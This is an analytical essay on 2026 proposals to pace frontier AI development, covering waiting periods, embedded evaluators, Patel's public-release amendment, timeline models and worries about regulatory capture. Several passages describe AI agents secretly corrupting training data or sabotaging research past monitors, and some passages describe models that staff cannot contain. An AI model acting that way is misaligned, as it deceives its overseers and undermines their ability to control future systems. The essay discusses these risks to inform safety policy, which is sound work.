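In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of badly behaved agents could do. He proposed three steps:

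1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law might forbid such an agreement.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

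*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law based on five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes most of the principles at length, and *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) summarises all five.

| Principle | Part of the risk it acts on | How a company might comply without reducing that risk |
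|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks whenever training or internal use of a new frontier model begins, and disclose serious incidents | Hidden capability | Write a favourable assessment and classify incidents as minor |
| Submit models to tests by the government or licensed third parties, with government power to block releases, training and internal use | Hidden capability and speed | Submit a version with safeguards that its own staff later switch off |
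| Admit evaluators with roughly the access of an employee | Hidden capability | Limit what the evaluators may publish |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones | Speed | Improve models in many steps, each too small to count |
| Obey limits on training or deploying models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Speed | Tune a model to score just below a threshold |

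The power to block training and internal use is the largest change from June. It would let officials act on a model that its developer never intended to release, which they cannot do under current American law. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing AI risk is so weak. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which officials could apply without deciding whether a particular model was safe.

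Embedded evaluators would help with every other rule in the table, because they could see whether staff had switched off a safeguard or split a large improvement into small ones. They could presumably also try unreleased models themselves, which METR did not do at Anthropic. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors answer to the regulator, so the comparison would fail if a company could choose its evaluators or censor their reports.

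None of the five principles would let anyone outside the company use its best model, so they do little about unequal access. The waiting rule, for example, restricts only research that makes future models more capable. During the wait, a chief executive could still use the new model to plan a lobbying campaign or find flaws in a rival's software.

### How much time would a wait buy?

Companies save many versions of a model during training, so a rule that delays internal use has to specify which version starts the waiting period. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company file a "hash", a short fingerprint of a version's exact weights, with an auditor. Staff could use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over, and the auditor could later check that the model in use was the one on file. The rule would cover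 a whole family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, which would make it harder to avoid the wait by advancing in small steps.

annawang would let the company keep training the model during the wait. Forbidding that would give developers a reason to save fewer versions for testing.

During a wait, a company also continues its research with the best model that has already completed its wait, which may be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this with a mathematical model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait for each new model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

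Lifland used the group's model to study earlier milestones. In it, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The two analyses agree fairly well, but they use the same forecasting model, so an error in it could affect both. Lifland says the uncertainty is high.

Amodei hoped in September that slowing down would give safety work "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock calculated that a 60-day wait would produce a delay of 126 days, about a third of a year. That is 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, down from 2.6 for a 14-day wait. If this ratio keeps falling as the wait lengthens, a one-year delay would require a wait of more than 174 days. The initial wait in Amodei's proposal is shorter than that, but he would allow the responsible agency to lengthen it substantially,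 so it could reach that figure.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he thinks this is far too short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and now compares Amodei's offer to slowing to 85. Parekh reports that Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

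Another of Anthropic's measures could widen the internal–external gap. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers (programs that detect attempted misuse). This keeps a new model from outsiders who might misuse it, but after 14 days Anthropic's staff can use it to build the next one.

### Patel's amendment

Two days after Amodei's November essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed an amendment to address that gap. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) supports the waiting period but would require the model to be publicly available throughout it. No company could use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to the model for at least 90 days.

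Patel doesn't want companies to release every model as soon as they have trained it. They could first add safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research so that foreign competitors couldn't use it to catch up. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Claude Mythos in its own AI research only if it also sold Claude Fable, the version with safeguards for general use.

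He expects the gap to grow without such a rule. A public release takes work that contributes nothing to automated AI research, such as building safeguards, dealing with lawyers and teaching the model to make slides. If new models start to replace office workers, each release may also provoke the public and the government. The income from today's models may seem small to a company that expects far more from reaching superintelligence first.

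The amendment addresses all three parts of the risk. Customers and researchers could examine a model before it helped build a successor, more people could use it, and its developer would have to wait. The amendment is narrower than Cotra's suggestion that companies be required to sell any model they use internally, because it restricts only the building of successors.

A company could still satisfy the wording with a nominal release, by charging a price that almost nobody could pay or allowing each customer only a few questions a day. Even after a good-faith release, outsiders could not measure the ability that matters most for the feedback loop if the public version refused to do AI research. Embedded evaluators could test the unrestricted version, so Patel's rule would work better alongside Amodei's than instead of it.

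### Is a model too unsafe to release too unsafe to build its successor?

Patel mainly argues that a company can't consistently say that a model is too dangerous for the public and then let it develop the next generation of AI. He compares this to leaving a dog at home alone with a baby because the dog is too dangerous to take to the park. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, he doubts they would catch a group of agents secretly corrupting the training data for the next model. He therefore thinks a company must solve the problems of public release, along with others, before it automates its research.

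The obvious reply is that public and internal use need different safeguards. In public use, the main danger may be the customer. If a model can design a pathogen and obeys everyone, it is dangerous to release because some customers will ask it to design one. The same model might do little harm in a laboratory where vetted staff never make that request. Inside the company, the main danger is that the model will pursue a goal of its own. Such a model might treat customers well and sabotage only research. Solving one problem therefore doesn't guarantee progress on the other, and the subset claim is too strong.

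But internal use is not automatically safer just because fewer people are involved. Suppose safeguards miss one harmful request in 100,000. If malicious customers make a million such requests, ten get through, while a laboratory whose staff make none has no such failures. Now suppose the laboratory's agents carry out a million research tasks a day, and one in 100,000 contains sabotage that the monitors miss. Ten acts of sabotage then go undetected every day, and some may affect the next model.

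The strength of Patel's argument depends on why the company is holding the model back. If staff can't contain the model, as employees told Axios was true of some unreleased models, Patel is right that the company shouldn't let it write its successor's training code. If the company is waiting for better misuse classifiers, as Anthropic says it is, the argument is much weaker.

A law could make the company give its reason and have evaluators check it. If the problem was control, the company could not use the model for capability research at all. If the problem was misuse, it might be enough to give the model to selected outside researchers for 90 days. These researchers would probably learn more about sabotage than ordinary customers would, because few customers run thousands of agents on a company's training code. But with this exception, the company could describe every problem as misuse,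 and the public would have to rely on the evaluators to contradict it.

### A leader and a follower three months apart

In a simple example of how the rules could affect competition, two companies each build three models in sequence, and the follower finishes its first model three months after the leader. Each new model doubles the speed of research. A company needs six months to build its second model with the first one's help, and three months to build its third with the second one's help.

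Under the waiting rule, a company must wait three months after finishing a model before using it for capability research. Under the release rule, it must wait until the model has been public for three months. Until then, it continues its research with the previous model. Companies normally release a model four months after finishing it, but under the release rule they hurry and release it after two.

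The three-month waiting rule delays the leader's second model by only a month and a half. The old model would need 12 months to do the whole job, so it does a quarter of the work during the wait. The first model then does the remaining three quarters in 4.5 months, and the leader finishes in month 7.5 instead of month 6.

| Event (month) | No rule | Waiting rule | Release rule |
|---|---|---|---|
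| Leader finishes model 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public can use the leader's model 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Leader can use model 1 for capability research | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Leader finishes model 2 | 6 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Public can use the leader's model 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Leader can use model 2 for capability research | 6 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| Leader finishes model 3 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| Follower finishes its own model 2 | 9 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
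| Follower finishes its own model 3 | 12 | 15 | 17 |

If both companies obey the same rule, the leader stays three months ahead in every column, but those three months are a smaller fraction of a model generation. With no rule, the leader takes three months to get from model 2 to model 3, so it is a full generation ahead when it finishes. The same step takes 4.5 months under the waiting rule, which makes the lead about two thirds of a generation, and 5.5 months under the release rule, which makes it just over half.

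The rules differ more in how they affect secrecy. Without a rule, the leader's second model finishes building the third a month before the public can use the second. Under the waiting rule, the second model works on the third for a month and a half, and is still secret for the first month. The release rule prevents the second model from doing any of this work while it is secret.

The release rule also gives companies a reason to rush releases. If the leader took its usual four months to release model 1, it would finish model 2 in month 9.5 instead of 8.5. A company could save that month by cutting short its safety work before release, so the rule would need minimum standards for that work.

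A foreign competitor might ignore either rule. If it starts six months behind the leader and finishes its third model in month 15, the American lead falls from six months to three under the waiting rule and to one under the release rule. That loss is serious if Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. He wants tighter controls on exports to China to protect the lead. Lifland doubts that a purely domestic slowdown could last long enough, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international deal.

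### Would the rules keep smaller companies out?

Allyn (2026) reported for NPR, in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, that critics of the September proposals thought a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate those companies' power just as many others were trying to catch up. At first glance, a slowdown should instead make the leaders easier to catch. In the timeline, an exempt domestic follower finishes its third model in month 12, at the same time as a leader that obeys the waiting rule.

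The worry makes more sense if the rules also bind the followers. Amodei's law would exempt most small companies, but a company that came close to the frontier would lose its exemption just as it was about to challenge the leaders. It would then have to pay for tests, evaluators and security, and go through the 90-day waits. A company with billions of dollars in sales can keep earning during a wait, but a newcomer whose only asset is its first good model may have to ask investors for money to cover another three months of wages and chips.

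An agreement among the leaders could do more damage. Companies that jointly limit their progress don't have to fear that one of them will pull ahead, and they might then limit other kinds of competition. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult. He also wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a reasonable way to persuade companies to accept a slowdown, but critics fear that the leaders would keep their positions in just this way.

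David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). People who want regulation have similar concerns. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks President Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

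Parts of the November plan are hard to explain as an attempt at capture. A company looking for protection would normally want one weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and says that obeying the new law should not protect a company from liability. The plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs.

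That is good evidence about the proposal but not about the law that might follow. Congress could keep the testing requirements and drop the parts about states and liability. The agency would also need people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for the companies it would regulate. If it relied on those companies to set the capability thresholds, they could influence which competitors the law covered and when. The plan could therefore lead to capture even if Amodei's motives are sincere.

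### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy organisation, led a more personal attack. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

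The statement came out 12 days before Amodei's November plan, so it can't be a judgement on the five principles. Its signatories also don't share a remedy. They include Nate Soares, president of MIRI, which has long warned about superhuman AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster development as "Beff Jezos". Soares might want a much stricter law than Verdon, who might want none. They can agree that Anthropic shouldn't be trusted with so much power without agreeing on who should have it instead.

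Amodei responds to the charge of racing by arguing that responsible companies have more influence when they lead. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a good practice and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field, and that the method works to some extent from second place. Mowshowitz thinks the approach isn't worth it because competitors copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices, which he considers still inadequate. A binding waiting rule would partly address both arguments, since competitors would have to wait too.

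### Who profits from each position?

Anthropic would gain from rules that slowed its competitors equally, because it could spend more on safety without falling behind them. Parekh notes that its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay. Investors evidently didn't expect the plan to ruin the company, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of anything more. Anthropic also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which would deprive followers of a cheap way to catch up, according to Willison. The company says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

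OpenAI and Google would benefit in much the same way. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that both companies and Anthropic asked for strict limits on the same day. *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (Political Wire, 2026) suggests they may simply want to block new competitors.

Some opponents have commercial interests too. Jensen Huang dissented from the September call, and a slowdown could reduce his company Nvidia's chip sales. Several people who signed the statement against Anthropic run or helped to found other AI companies, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Igor Babuschkin of River AI and Verdon of Extropic. They might gain if customers and politicians trusted Anthropic less. Other signatories, such as the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, have no such obvious stake.

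Patel's amendment would instead help customers and smaller developers, who would get the leaders' best models sooner. The leaders would have to pay for releases they might prefer to avoid, so this is the hardest of the three proposals to explain as a favour to Anthropic or OpenAI, and probably the hardest to get them to accept.
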